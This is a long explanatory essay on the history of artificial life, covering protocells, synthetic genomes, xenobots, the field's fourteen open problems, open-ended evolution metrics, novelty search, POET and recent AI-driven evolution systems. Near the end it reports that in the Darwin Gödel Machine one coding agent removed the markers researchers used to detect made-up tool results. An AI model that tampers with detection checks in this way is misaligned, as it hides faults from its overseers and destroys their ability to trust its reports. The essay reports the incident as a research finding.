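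Bottom-up researchers build protocells, simplified objects that imitate some features of cells. Origin-of-life chemists use them to study how the earliest cells arose. In 2003 Martin Hanczyc, Shelly Fujikawa and Jack Szostak reported that small bubbles with walls of fatty acid could grow and divide without the machinery that cells use. Other groups want useful particles, whether or not they resemble early life. Hanczyc, working with Takashi Ikegami, Norman Packard and others, made oil droplets that move through water, driven by a chemical reaction at their surface. Jitka Čejková's droplets of decanol, an oily alcohol, move towards higher concentrations of salt and can grow arms. Such droplets do not copy themselves or pass on traits, but they might one day carry medicine to where the body needs it.

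The droplet researchers call their work artificial life, and Čejková published the work on the arms in the field's own journal. Szostak studies the origin of life, an older field with its own societies and funders. The standard that Gershenson and Čejková set for a convincing artificial cell would be hard for either group to meet. Such a cell would need a stable membrane that controls what passes in and out, a metabolism that makes some of its own components, and the ability to grow and copy itself along with its genetic information. As of 2021 nobody had made one. They noted that most papers with "artificial cell" in the title described particles that shared as little as one property with a living cell.

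### Synthetic genomes and xenobots

The top-down approach produced cells that are clearly alive. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory in the United States, announced that it had assembled the whole genome of one species of *Mycoplasma* bacterium, more than a million letters long, from laboratory-made DNA and transplanted it into cells of a related species. The cells began to use the new genome and divided into colonies that contained no other. In 2016 the institute cut the genome down, by trial and error, to 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that can grow by itself in the laboratory. The team could not say what 149 of them did.

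The press called the 2010 cell artificial life, but Venter's team described it as a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. The research belongs to synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms by rewriting their DNA. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Carol Cleland objects to counting such work as a new form of life. She compares it to rebuilding a car with some plastic parts and saying, "Look, I created an alternative car!" She is right about the 2010 cell, because its genome was a copy and the rest of the cell came from an existing bacterium. The minimal cell is more interesting for Langton's purposes. He had asked how little a pattern needs in order to reproduce, and the institute asked the same question about a bacterium and got a number. That number applies to one kind of bacterium with all its food supplied, so it can't be used to work out what life in general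 requires.

Synthetic biology has far more money than artificial life has ever had, because it could lead to drugs, fuels and materials. In 2009 ExxonMobil agreed to pay Venter's company, Synthetic Genomics, up to $300 million for work on fuel from algae. That is more than six times what NSF gave BEACON over the centre's whole existence, and BEACON also covered subjects other than artificial life.

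Xenobots are more closely connected to the field. Josh Bongard, who had worked with Lipson on robots that model their own bodies, and the biologist Michael Levin led the project that announced them in 2020. The team used a genetic algorithm to test body shapes in simulation, much as Sims had done, and a microsurgeon then built the best ones from the skin and heart cells of frog embryos. The resulting clumps were less than a millimetre across and moved by themselves. In 2021 the team reported that xenobots could also push loose frog cells into piles, some of which became new xenobots. No known animal or plant reproduces this way, but the process stops when the loose cells run out, and the offspring do not inherit their parent's shape. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded the work. Gershenson and Čejková place xenobots outside traditional wet artificial life but say that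 its tools made them possible.

People still use the old name for some of the chemistry. In September 2026 Čejková gave a talk called *Artificial Life in the Wet Lab*. Scientific American found that this branch usually gets the most respect from other scientists. People have also started to worry about what it might produce. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Venter, Szostak and Lenski, warned in Science against making bacteria from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known organisms use, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of the 38 knew how to build cells, but nobody could yet make a mirror-image one. It would be the nearest thing to life "as it could be" that chemists have seriously discussed.

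### What leaving gained, and the claims that nobody took

The software branch gained the most from leaving artificial life. A film studio that wants animated bats, or a company that wants a shorter delivery route, can use a method whether or not it is true of animals. Maynard Smith's objection that the field had no facts does not matter to these users, who can see whether the film looks right or the route is shorter. Agent-based modelling has advanced more slowly because its users want to explain something real, so they face the old complaints about toy models.

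The robot branch gained less from leaving artificial life. Its commercial success came from Brooks's hand-designed controllers, while the researchers who evolved their robots mostly moved from one small academic community into others. The chemistry branch has the richest neighbouring field of the three, synthetic biology, but that field's money shouldn't be counted as a gain from leaving. Venter came from genomics and had never been part of artificial life, and Rasmussen and Čejková, who had been part of it, are still there.

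None of the fields that absorbed these branches adopted the Strong Claim. Evolutionary computation researchers do not argue that their strings are alive, and economists and animators have no use for the idea. Synthetic biologists work with things that were already alive. The chemists who start from lifeless matter come closest to Langton's promise to make life, but he expected their route to reveal little more about the range of possible life. These fields did not take up open-ended evolution either, although deep learning laboratories later did.

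Nobody in these branches took up Langton's search for a general theory of life, which had been his main reason for building anything. A few people elsewhere are still looking for one. Chris Kempes, a mathematical biologist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that he expects "a complete theory of life". He studies statistics about organisms on Earth, such as the way metabolic rate increases with body mass, and tries to derive the patterns from physics so that they would hold for life anywhere. Unlike Langton, he does not depend on building new forms of life.

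## The field's lists of open problems and its own anniversary reviews

People who stayed in artificial life have several times written down their goals and progress. The best-known result is a list of fourteen open problems from the seventh artificial life conference, in 2000. Such a list shows newcomers where to start and lets people check later whether the field has progressed. In *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues (2000) followed the example of David Hilbert's 1900 list, which guided much of twentieth-century mathematics, though they noted that Hilbert had a large body of exact theory to build on.

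The nine authors, who included Packard, Rasmussen, Ray and Adami, had all sat on the conference's closing panel. They chose from a longer list, took suggestions from the audience and called the result "not completely democratic". Five of the problems ask how life arises from the non-living:

1. Make a very simple organism in the laboratory out of molecules.
2. Get life to arise in an artificial chemistry, a program in which simulated molecules collide and react by fixed rules.
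3. Find out whether life could have a fundamentally different organisation, for example one without genes.
4. Simulate a single-celled organism over its whole life cycle.
5. Explain how physical processes in living things give rise to symbols and rules.

Five are about what living systems can and cannot do:

6. Determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life.
7. Find the minimal conditions under which evolution moves from special-purpose responses to general ones, such as an immune system that can recognise almost any invader.
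8. Create a formal framework for building systems with many levels, as in molecules, cells and organs.
9. Determine how far people can predict the evolutionary effects of altering organisms and ecosystems.
10. Develop a theory of how evolving systems transmit, process and generate information.

The last four connect life with mind, machines and culture:

11. Show intelligence and mind emerging in an artificial living system.
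12. Assess how machines will influence the next major transition in evolution, a change on the scale of the origin of many-celled life or of language.
13. Provide a quantitative model of how cultural and biological evolution affect each other.
14. Establish ethical principles for artificial life.

Bedau and colleagues considered the last four challenges more speculative than the rest, and suggested reading the list as "ten challenges plus four areas of investigation". They saw a chance of "some significant progress" on the first ten within a decade.

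### Four of the problems against the record

Problem 1 has the clearest conditions. The organism must form from simple materials, enclose itself, draw energy from light or simple chemicals, and carry information in primitive genes. It must also copy itself, evolve and die. By 2000 chemists had molecules that copied themselves and evolved a little and, separately, small fatty compartments that multiplied, but nobody had combined the two in one system that could keep itself going.

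According to Gershenson and Čejková, nobody had made life from non-living material by 2021, and in October 2025 Stepney still found "no credible examples of life artificially produced from non-living starting points". The Venter Institute's minimal bacterium does not count, because Bedau and colleagues had said in advance that stripping down an existing cell might point towards a solution without being one.

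Researchers agree on that verdict, but not on how to judge how close anyone has come. In 2020 *On the "Life-Likeness" of Synthetic Cells* discussed judging cells in the spirit of the Turing test, which assesses a machine's intelligence by its conversation without first defining intelligence. But a judge who scores cells against a theory of living systems is again relying on a definition of life. The paper replies that such scoring is realistic because biologists understand single cells much better than psychologists understand human intelligence. Two years later *A four-track perspective for bottom-up synthetic cells* still treated as open whether synthetic and natural life belong in the same category. Despite both doubts, a chemist could still recognise a droplet that met all the conditions set in 2000.

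Problem 2 requires simulated molecules to organise themselves into something that stably rebuilds itself, replicates and evolves. Bedau and colleagues wrote that self-copying programs arising in a memory filled with random instructions would not be enough, unless lower-level parts also created and maintained the programs' internal organisation and boundaries.

In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported something very like the case that the 2000 wording excluded. According to the reading list *'But this is experimental philosophy!'*, self-copying programs arose in some computational media but not in others, without anyone having written one. This goes well beyond Tierra, whose ancestor program Ray wrote by hand. It still doesn't meet the condition set in 2000, and critics can't be accused of changing the standard in response, because the condition was already 24 years old.

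Whether this is the right condition may depend on how life is defined. Stepney describes two camps among people who define life, one stressing self-construction and self-maintenance and the other Darwinian evolution. Bedau and colleagues required both. Ray's definition required only replication and open-ended evolution, so someone who accepted it would care much less about who made the boundaries. *Origins of life* (2025), which introduces the collection containing Stepney's review, concedes that whether virtual life is possible depends at least partly on the definition chosen.

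Problem 6 contains two questions. The first is which features all evolutionary processes, or at least broad classes of them, share. Survival of the flattest, which researchers have seen in both digital organisms and a virus, is a small part of an answer. The second is whether different processes, such as evolution in chemistry and in computers, have different potential. There is also the old question of what would happen if evolution started again. In Avida, EQU evolved in fewer than half of the populations that shared an ancestor and a set of rewards, so it was not inevitable, and neither was the route to it.

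But Avida's rewards were fixed, so its evolution was hardly open-ended, and Bedau and colleagues had named unlocking the "full potential of evolution in digital media" as a preliminary step. Nobody has yet completed that step. Most artificial evolutionary systems level off, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), and *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) finds no consensus on how to measure open-endedness. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports considerable agreement about the behaviour that marks it, such as continuing adaptive novelty, but less about what produces it. The biosphere is the only known example of open-ended evolution, and nobody can yet reproduce the process, so it is hard to find out which of its features are inevitable.

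Problem 11 is the one where the most has changed outside the field. Bedau and colleagues ranked the signs of mind from easiest to hardest to detect, starting with flexible behaviour in a changing environment, then internal states that mean something to the system, and finally consciousness. For them, progress would mean more sophisticated behaviour emerging from "increasingly impoverished initial conditions". Language models now behave flexibly across a wide range of tasks, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is far from impoverished, and few researchers would call them living systems.

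Some artificial life researchers have therefore started with intelligent systems and looked for life in them. *OpenLife* (2026) gives language-model agents a memory that can reorganise itself, background processes that run in parallel, and limited resources in an open environment. It reports that agents rewrote their own identities and adapted to hostile surroundings, and it thanks seven agents by name as participants in the research. This approach reverses problem 11, so it could not have solved that problem. The paper calls its system a foothold and "not the final answer".

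### Too difficult or too vague?

Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021, in a single sentence, that none of the fourteen problems had been solved. Aguilar and colleagues had written in 2014 that there had been advances on all fourteen but that all remained open. Neither paper goes through the list, and the two verdicts are not independent, since Carlos Gershenson is an author of both papers. For the four problems above, though, the record supports both verdicts.

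One possible reason is that the problems are extremely hard, and some of them clearly are. For Problem 4, Bedau and colleagues calculated that simulating a whole cell molecule by molecule until it divides would require at least 10³ times the volume and 10¹² times the duration of the largest simulations of the day. Together that is a factor of 10¹⁵, or about fifty doublings of computing power. At one doubling every eighteen months to two years, this takes 75 to 100 years, which is why they expected the simulation to be possible "this century". A problem like that can stay open for decades even if nothing is wrong with the question.

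Only problems 1, 2, 4 and 11 on the list involve producing something that others could inspect. The rest involve determining, explaining or evaluating something, or developing a theory, and it is hard to imagine anyone finishing a task such as establishing ethical principles for artificial life. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged that stating each challenge precisely enough to measure progress was "often beyond our grasp", and hoped that arguing over proposed solutions would sharpen the questions.

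They also left out what they called the most notable missing question, the nature of life itself, because several of the problems presuppose it and answering those would mean answering it too. Taken strictly, this means that part of the list can't be settled until life is defined, which could take a long time. Stepney cites a survey of 123 definitions, many in conflict. In July 2026 the special issue *What is Life?* (2026) printed an email discussion among 68 researchers, whose definitions Michael Levin's laboratory had sorted by machine learning to look for common patterns. Problem 1 avoids the difficulty by setting out its own conditions, but Problem 11 requires people to agree both that the system is alive and that it has a mind.

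Gershenson and Čejková explained the lack of progress in software differently. They argued that a formal system cannot change its own axioms and that open-ended evolution may require doing so. They wondered whether the same limit explained why AI systems were all specialists. It evidently did not, because general-purpose AI systems have since appeared and run on ordinary computers. The argument is doubtful for evolution too, because the biosphere evolved under laws of physics that, as far as anyone knows, don't change either.

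Because of these supposed limits, Gershenson and Čejková expected chemistry to produce the first system that most people would call alive. They called it "a blind guess" whether anyone would make or find a different form of life by 2050, though in 1991 Farmer and Belin had been willing to name a date.

### What the later reviews count as success

Aguilar and colleagues (2014) sorted the field's work into themes. Their abstract gives the number as fourteen but lists thirteen: origins of life, autonomy, self-organisation, adaptation, ecology, artificial societies, behaviour, computational biology, artificial chemistries, information, living technology, art and philosophy. They counted the journal's papers on each theme since 1993 and found that adaptation, which covers evolution, development and learning, had dominated.

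The review treated absorption into biology as success. It quotes a later definition by Langton, from 1998, under which artificial life is the study of nature, including human beings and their artefacts, and the phrase should eventually mean the same as "biology". The review said this was happening, because biologists routinely used computational models that would have counted as artificial life twenty years earlier. But that does not show that biologists got the models from artificial life, and the review itself says that theoretical biology came first.

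Their main forecast, that artificial life would replace AI as the most important "synthetic discipline of cognitive science", was wrong. They expected this because artificial life had the tools to study minds that depend on living bodies. They noted in a footnote that the phrase "artificial intelligence" had peaked in books around 1988 and had declined since. Twelve years later, artificial life researchers are building simulated worlds out of language models in *OpenLife* and in *TerraLingua* (2026), whose agents develop their activities without a set objective.

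The review also repeats the idea that living systems lie at the edge of chaos without mentioning the re-run that removed Packard's evidence, although it does cite later work on gene networks that supports the same idea. Its case for organisation over material rests on Stuart Kauffman's thought experiment about putting the whole biosphere through a giant blender. All the molecules would be there for a while, but the complex ones would soon decay with no organisation to sustain them. The announcement of a 2024 talk, Infosys Prize's *Artificial life unveiled*, makes the same point with two sealed jars of water, fish eggs and plant seeds. One grows into an ecosystem, while the other, in which the DNA has been scrambled, turns into black sludge.

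The blender and the jars both show that life needs organisation, which no biologist disputes. Langton had to show that the right organisation would be enough in any suitable material. Neither example can show this, because both leave the chemistry in place. The talk's question was "Why can't ALife still become life?"

The journal's anniversary texts of 2024 are more about the field than about life. Dorin and Stepney opened the thirtieth volume by recalling Langton's aim of a general theory and calling the volume "a milestone worth celebrating", though a journal can last that long without getting any closer to such a theory. In the last issue of the year, Randall Beer (2024) applied Langton's slogan to the field by adding "(A)" to it in his title, *(A)Life as It Could Be*. Inman Harvey followed with a two-page *Comment on Randall D. Beer's "A(Life) as It Could Be"*. Earlier, in *Artificial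 Life—Next Generation Perspectives*, Witkowski, Ikegami and colleagues (2020) had valued the community as a place for ideas that fit no single mainstream field.

*Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) reviews 25 years of work on "evoloops", a variant of Langton's loop. Langton's loop copies itself exactly, whereas evoloops vary as they reproduce. Work on evoloops showed that Darwinian evolution can happen in a deterministic cellular automaton. Sayama and Nehaniv acknowledge that there was then relatively little activity until interest in open-ended evolution revived the work.

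Stepney's 2025 review contains the most useful admission. Researchers usually study one mechanism of life at a time and hard-code or leave out the rest. They learn a lot about that mechanism, but each group uses its own virtual world, assumptions and interfaces, so nobody can combine the pieces into a whole organism. She proposes shared designs and libraries of documented components. Her diagnosis fits the record on problem 2 better than any argument about formal limits, and other people can act on it. By contrast, the call for *Artificial Life in the Wild*, a workshop at the ALIFE 2026 conference, announces that artificial life "has left the lab", which Gershenson and Čejková had listed in 2021 as a challenge for the coming decades.

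Insiders, often the same ones, wrote all of these texts. Bedau led the work on the 2000 list, co-edited the 2024 issue on open-ended evolution and received ISAL's lifetime achievement award (2025). Dorin and Stepney edit the journal. On the central question of whether anyone has made life, these insiders do not exaggerate the field's achievements, as one might expect them to. Their answer matches that of an outsider, Scientific American.

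The admission does them little harm, however, because an open problem is a reason to carry on. Aguilar and colleagues write that the fourteen "continue to serve as guidelines". The bias is easier to see in what the reviews omit. Aguilar and colleagues, Gershenson and Čejková, and Stepney never compare the field's results with what biologists learned about life over the same decades, even though the minimal cell came out of a genomics laboratory. Nor do they ask which of the fourteen problems might be misconceived. Bedau and colleagues invited others to add to the list, but gave no way to remove a problem except by solving it.

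## Open-ended evolution and its return in deep learning laboratories

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish counted about six of the fourteen open problems of 2000 that depend on whether anyone can build an artificial system that keeps evolving new kinds of things. Standish, a computational scientist at the University of New South Wales, thought this was by far the biggest issue at the conference that produced the list. He wrote that Tierra and Avida both generate a rich variety of organisms at first, "yet ultimately peter out".

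### Why the digital worlds settled down

Standish measured whether Tierra's organisms became more complex over time. Program length is a poor measure of complexity, because much of a long program may do nothing. So he made the organisms from one run interact in pairs and treated two of them as equivalent if they behaved identically in every pairing. He counted an instruction as significant if every possible change to it altered the organism's behaviour.

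In Ray's handwritten ancestor, 62 of the 80 instructions mattered. Standish let Tierra execute six billion instructions, giving organisms processor time in proportion to their length so that short ones had no advantage. The organisms grew to as many as 526 instructions, but their complexity did not increase. One that appeared after 3.3 billion steps was 397 instructions long, and only 28 of them mattered. A fuller measure of complexity, which took about eight years of processor time to calculate, did not increase either. Standish acknowledged that the run was not especially long and that complexity might need more time to grow.

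The usual explanation was that the organisms soon exhausted the possibilities of a simple world. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* gave a more specific account. On Earth, most sunlight goes unused, so a new kind of organism can often survive without displacing an old one. Artificial worlds usually fill up almost at once with organisms that use all the available energy. Maley pointed out that the first parasites in Tierra found a new way to live, but later innovations mostly displaced earlier ones, so the population kept changing without becoming more diverse.

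### Bedau and Packard's activity statistics

To say that a system peters out is a judgement by eye. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, looked for a way to tell from outside whether a system was evolving. Six years later, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used a version of their method to compare an artificial world with the fossil record. It works like this:

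1. Choose the components to follow. They used genotypes in the artificial world and families of organisms in the fossil record.
2. Give each component a counter that goes up by one in every time step in which the component exists. The count is its *activity*. The idea is that natural selection removes what does not help, so a component that lasts is probably useful.
3. At each time step, count the components to get the *diversity*. Add up their activities and divide by the diversity to get the *mean activity*.
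4. Run a "neutral shadow" of the artificial world. Births and deaths happen at the same moments as in the real run, and the mutation rate is the same, but the program picks at random which creatures reproduce and which die. Genotypes in the shadow can last only by luck. Comparing the two runs gives an age beyond which a genotype probably owes its survival to being well adapted.
5. Add up the activities of the components that are close to this age and divide by the diversity. The result, the *new activity*, shows whether useful innovations are still arriving. Then subtract the shadow's new and mean activity from those of the real run.

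Suppose a population has three genotypes, which have existed for 2, 5 and 9 time steps, and "close to the threshold" means between 4 and 6. The diversity is 3, the mean activity is 16/3 or about 5.3, and the new activity is 5/3 or about 1.7.

Bedau and colleagues sorted long-term behaviour into three classes, in which "unbounded" means roughly that a quantity keeps growing at least in proportion to time:

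| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive evolution | bounded | zero | zero | Every shadow run, and Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates with frequent interactions |
| 3. Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | The fossil record |

In Echo, a model by John Holland, the inventor of the genetic algorithm, agents collect resources, fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, the frequency of interactions and the tax on staying alive, and diversity levelled off every time. In the fossil data, which covered 7,111 families in one set and 3,358 families of marine animals in another, diversity rose over more than 500 million years despite mass extinctions. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*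 (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) had already found the same contrast between the biosphere and two other artificial systems. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system belonged to class 3, and called building one "among the very highest priorities" of the field.

The fossil side of the comparison is weaker than the artificial side. Nobody can run a neutral shadow of the Earth, so the researchers assumed that any family that left fossils had proved its adaptive value. They also acknowledged that more fossils are available from recent periods than from older ones, which exaggerates the growth.

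In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish proposed the break-up of the supercontinent Pangaea as another possible cause of the growth. The number of species on a landmass rises roughly with its area to the power 0.3. Each of six equal continents would therefore hold about 58 per cent as many species as the original, and if few species crossed between them, the six together would hold 3.5 times as many. He called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. If it is even roughly right, much of the increase since the Permian period came from geography, which no artificial world had included.

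The test also turned out to be easier to pass than Bedau and colleagues expected. Maley wrote a series of toy models on a 256-by-256 grid. In the third, simulated parasites, each a string of 32 bits, spread across a fixed landscape of hosts and did better the more of their bits matched the host's. He stopped the model when half the grid was full, arguing that life on Earth is also still spreading into the space available to it. He judged that diversity was unbounded and new activity was positive, although he had to extrapolate because new activity had not yet exceeded the shadow's when the run ended. Maley concluded from the "underwhelming success" of such a simple model that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measured.

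Channon presented a more serious candidate, a world called Geb, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. Its agents live on a 20-by-20 grid and have neural networks that grow according to their genes. They can turn, move, mate with the agent in front of them or kill it. Survival depends only on these encounters. Geb passed the test. Channon then looked for faults in the test and corrected the worst, which was in its use of the shadow run. Geb passed the revised version too. Two other researchers later tried and failed to get deliberately unlifelike systems through the revised test.

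Bedau and colleagues had acknowledged a weakness that remained. A person has to decide what the components are before counting them, so the statistics may miss a new *kind* of component, such as the first many-celled body in a world of single cells. *TerraLingua*, a 2026 paper on communities of language-model agents, makes the same criticism of most definitions of open-endedness.

### Searching for novelty directly

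According to Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, the results from Geb did not seem to reach the diversity or complexity of nature. Many researchers thought the remedy was a more detailed and lifelike world. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, tried a much simpler approach. They reasoned that if an open-ended system is one that keeps producing new forms, a program can search for new forms directly, in any setting.

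They presented this at an artificial life conference, but they were also addressing machine learning, where programs usually improve by following a score that measures how close they are to a goal. Such a score can mislead the program. In a later paper, *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compared the problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens only when they push them together. A robot that scores points for being near the exit of a maze may likewise get stuck in a dead end right beside the exit.

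Novelty search replaces the score with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is. In the maze, a robot's behaviour might be just its end point. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were very unusual when they first appeared, and scores each new robot by the average distance from its end point to the nearest end points in the archive and the current population. A robot whose three nearest end points are 2, 3 and 4 units away scores 3, while one whose nearest are 20, 22 and 24 units away scores 22 and is much more likely to have offspring. Early robots earn points for hitting a wall that no other robot has hit. After a while the walls are no longer new, and robots can only do something new by getting further into the maze.

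Novelty search reached the maze's exit in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded and the other search almost always failed. In the later paper, novelty search also evolved two-legged walkers that got significantly further than those selected for walking.

Lehman and Stanley argued convincingly that novelty search does not amount to trying everything. A robot can have endlessly many different neural networks, but it can end up in only so many places in the maze, so the program has far fewer behaviours to explore than networks. This also limits what novelty search can show about open-ended evolution, because a fixed maze runs out of new places. The programmer also has to choose which differences in behaviour count, much as Bedau and colleagues had to choose their components. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged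 that they had replaced the more common idea of open-endedness, a continuing supply of *adaptive* traits, with a simpler one.

### Letting the problems evolve too

Stanley and Lehman took the idea to Uber AI Labs, where they worked with Rui Wang and Jeff Clune. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) replaced the fixed maze with courses that evolve along with the creatures that run them.

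POET's creatures are simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a small neural network. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. An obstacle course is a short list of numbers that set the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the size and number of the steps and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one walker on flat ground and keeps doing three things:

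- It makes new courses by randomly changing the numbers of courses that a walker can already get through. It throws out those that are too easy or too hard for the walker they would start with, and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest. At most 20 courses are active at a time, and the oldest make way for new ones.
- It trains each walker on its own course. At every training step it tries 512 random variations of the neural network and shifts the network towards those that did well.
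- From time to time it tries every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

These transfers sometimes helped in ways that would have been hard to plan. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on bent knees, and further training did not change this. One of its descendants, on a course with small stumps, kept tripping, but after several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump. When POET tried this upright walker on the flat course, the walker beat the shuffler and went on to develop a better gait. After the same amount of training, the upright walker scored 349 and the shuffler 309.

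Wang and colleagues ran POET three times, for about ten days each on 256 processor cores. They then trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had created and solved, five times per course. A course counted as solved if a walker reached the end and scored at least 230. On three of the courses, the new walkers' best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. They had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because a walker loses 100 points for falling and none for standing still.

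Training on a planned sequence of increasingly hard courses worked better, often solving the easiest of POET's difficult courses but not the harder ones. These comparisons favour POET, since it had already solved every target course. Wang and colleagues said that some analysis after the fact is hard to avoid with a program that has no target of its own. The experiment without transfers is more convincing because it compares both versions of POET over the whole range of possible courses. Without transfers, POET covered much less of that range and solved none of the hardest courses.

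POET's world is still finite because five kinds of number describe every course, and each has a maximum. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledged that the original had also struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

In *AI-Generating Algorithms* (2019), Clune contrasted two ways to build general AI. In the usual one, researchers discover the necessary parts by hand and hope to assemble them eventually. In the other, they build a process that produces the AI, as evolution produced human intelligence. He thought this second way would require algorithms that design neural networks, algorithms that design learning methods, and algorithms that generate the right training environments. POET was an early attempt at the last of these. Clune used evolution as proof that the method can work, but evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and nobody knows how much of that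 a computer could skip.

### Novel and learnable

By 2024 people were using "open-ended" in several senses. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a definition that depends on an observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as aircraft designs, proofs or versions of an agent. The observer looks at them in order and tries to predict later ones. The observer's average error in predicting artefact number *T* after seeing the first *t* is written ℓ(*t*, *T*).

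The system is *novel* if, for an observer who stops learning at any time *t*, there is always a later output that is harder to predict. Formally, for every *T* after *t* there is a later *T′* with ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). It is *learnable* if observing more of the system always improves the observer's predictions, so that ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both.

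A television showing random static is learnable but fails the novelty condition, because a viewer gradually learns what static is like and then sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it always shows something new, but it fails the learnability condition because watching one channel does not help to predict the next. In the paper's main illustration, a system that designs aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and a superintelligent alien might find none of them new.

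Under the DeepMind definition, open-endedness depends partly on the observer, because a system qualifies by producing things that surprise and teach that observer. Its inventors care most about human observers. Bedau and Packard wanted a measure that would work on fossils without an observer, and theirs is based on what lasts.

It also changes the question from whether a system is open-ended to how long it stays that way. Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so that is its horizon. Tierra would probably also count as open-ended until its parasites and hyper-parasites stopped surprising people.

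The definition is also broad enough to include AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from. Five years earlier, Wang and colleagues had written that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go would produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics. Hughes and colleagues partly agree. They call both AlphaGo and POET open-ended but narrow, and they expect POET to stall once its walkers can handle every possible terrain.

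*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) classifies the large language models of its time as general but not open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed body of data offers nothing new to an observer who has learned that data. The paper proposes combining language models with open-ended search. A language model has absorbed what people find interesting, so it can suggest promising changes and judge the results, which random mutation cannot do. The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended follows fairly easily from the paper's definition of open-endedness, since a machine that outdoes all people at discovery will surprise them. The definition cannot support the paper's separate prediction that improvement from scaling up alone would soon plateau.

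They also warned that an open-ended system is hard to steer because it is unpredictable by design. If its products become too complicated for people to understand, people can no longer supervise it, and by the definition it is no longer open-ended for them.

### Experiments since 2024

Work by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues bears on the second of the fourteen problems. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs' language has only ten instructions, and programs can overwrite their own code. The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result and cuts it in half again. Nothing rewards copying, but in about 40 per cent of runs, programs arose that overwrote their partners with copies of themselves, and these took over within 16,000 rounds. This could happen even without random mutations, because the programs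 kept altering each other. In another language, with a single instruction, self-copying programs are possible but none appeared.

So the outcome depends heavily on the language, and Ayala made a similar point about Avida. The experiment also concerns only how evolution starts, whereas Tierra ran into trouble later, when it already had replicators.

For decades, people found interesting artificial worlds by trying out rules and watching the results. The Automated Search for Artificial Life, by researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI, MIT and elsewhere, automated the watching. It gives images of each simulation to an AI model trained on pictures and captions, which turns every image into a list of numbers. The program can then use these numbers to look for a simulation that matches a description in words, one whose images keep differing from all its earlier ones, or a varied collection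 of simulations. In one test it searched all 262,144 (2¹⁸) relatives of the Game of Life in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and the number of its living neighbours. Judged by the model's numbers, some of them kept changing for longer than the Game of Life itself.

This is novelty search with an AI model as the observer, and Stanley was one of the researchers. The model was trained on photographs and drawings from the Internet, so it may miss kinds of novelty that people have never photographed or drawn. But it can evaluate a quarter of a million worlds, which no person would do.

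The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from Clune's group and Sakana AI, evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that the newer system tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements. It starts with one agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code and tests the result on programming problems. It keeps agents that work even if they score lower than their parents, because they may lead to better ones later, an idea taken from novelty search. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software bugs had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout,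 and only the code around it improved. Versions that kept no archive, or did not improve themselves, did worse. One agent that was supposed to stop making up the results of its tools removed the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also has language models propose changes to programs and keeps the better ones, but people supply the problem and an automatic way to score the answers. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. These impressive results come from the goal-directed kind of evolution that engineers have always preferred, and AlphaEvolve maintains a variety of programs because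 that helps it reach the target.

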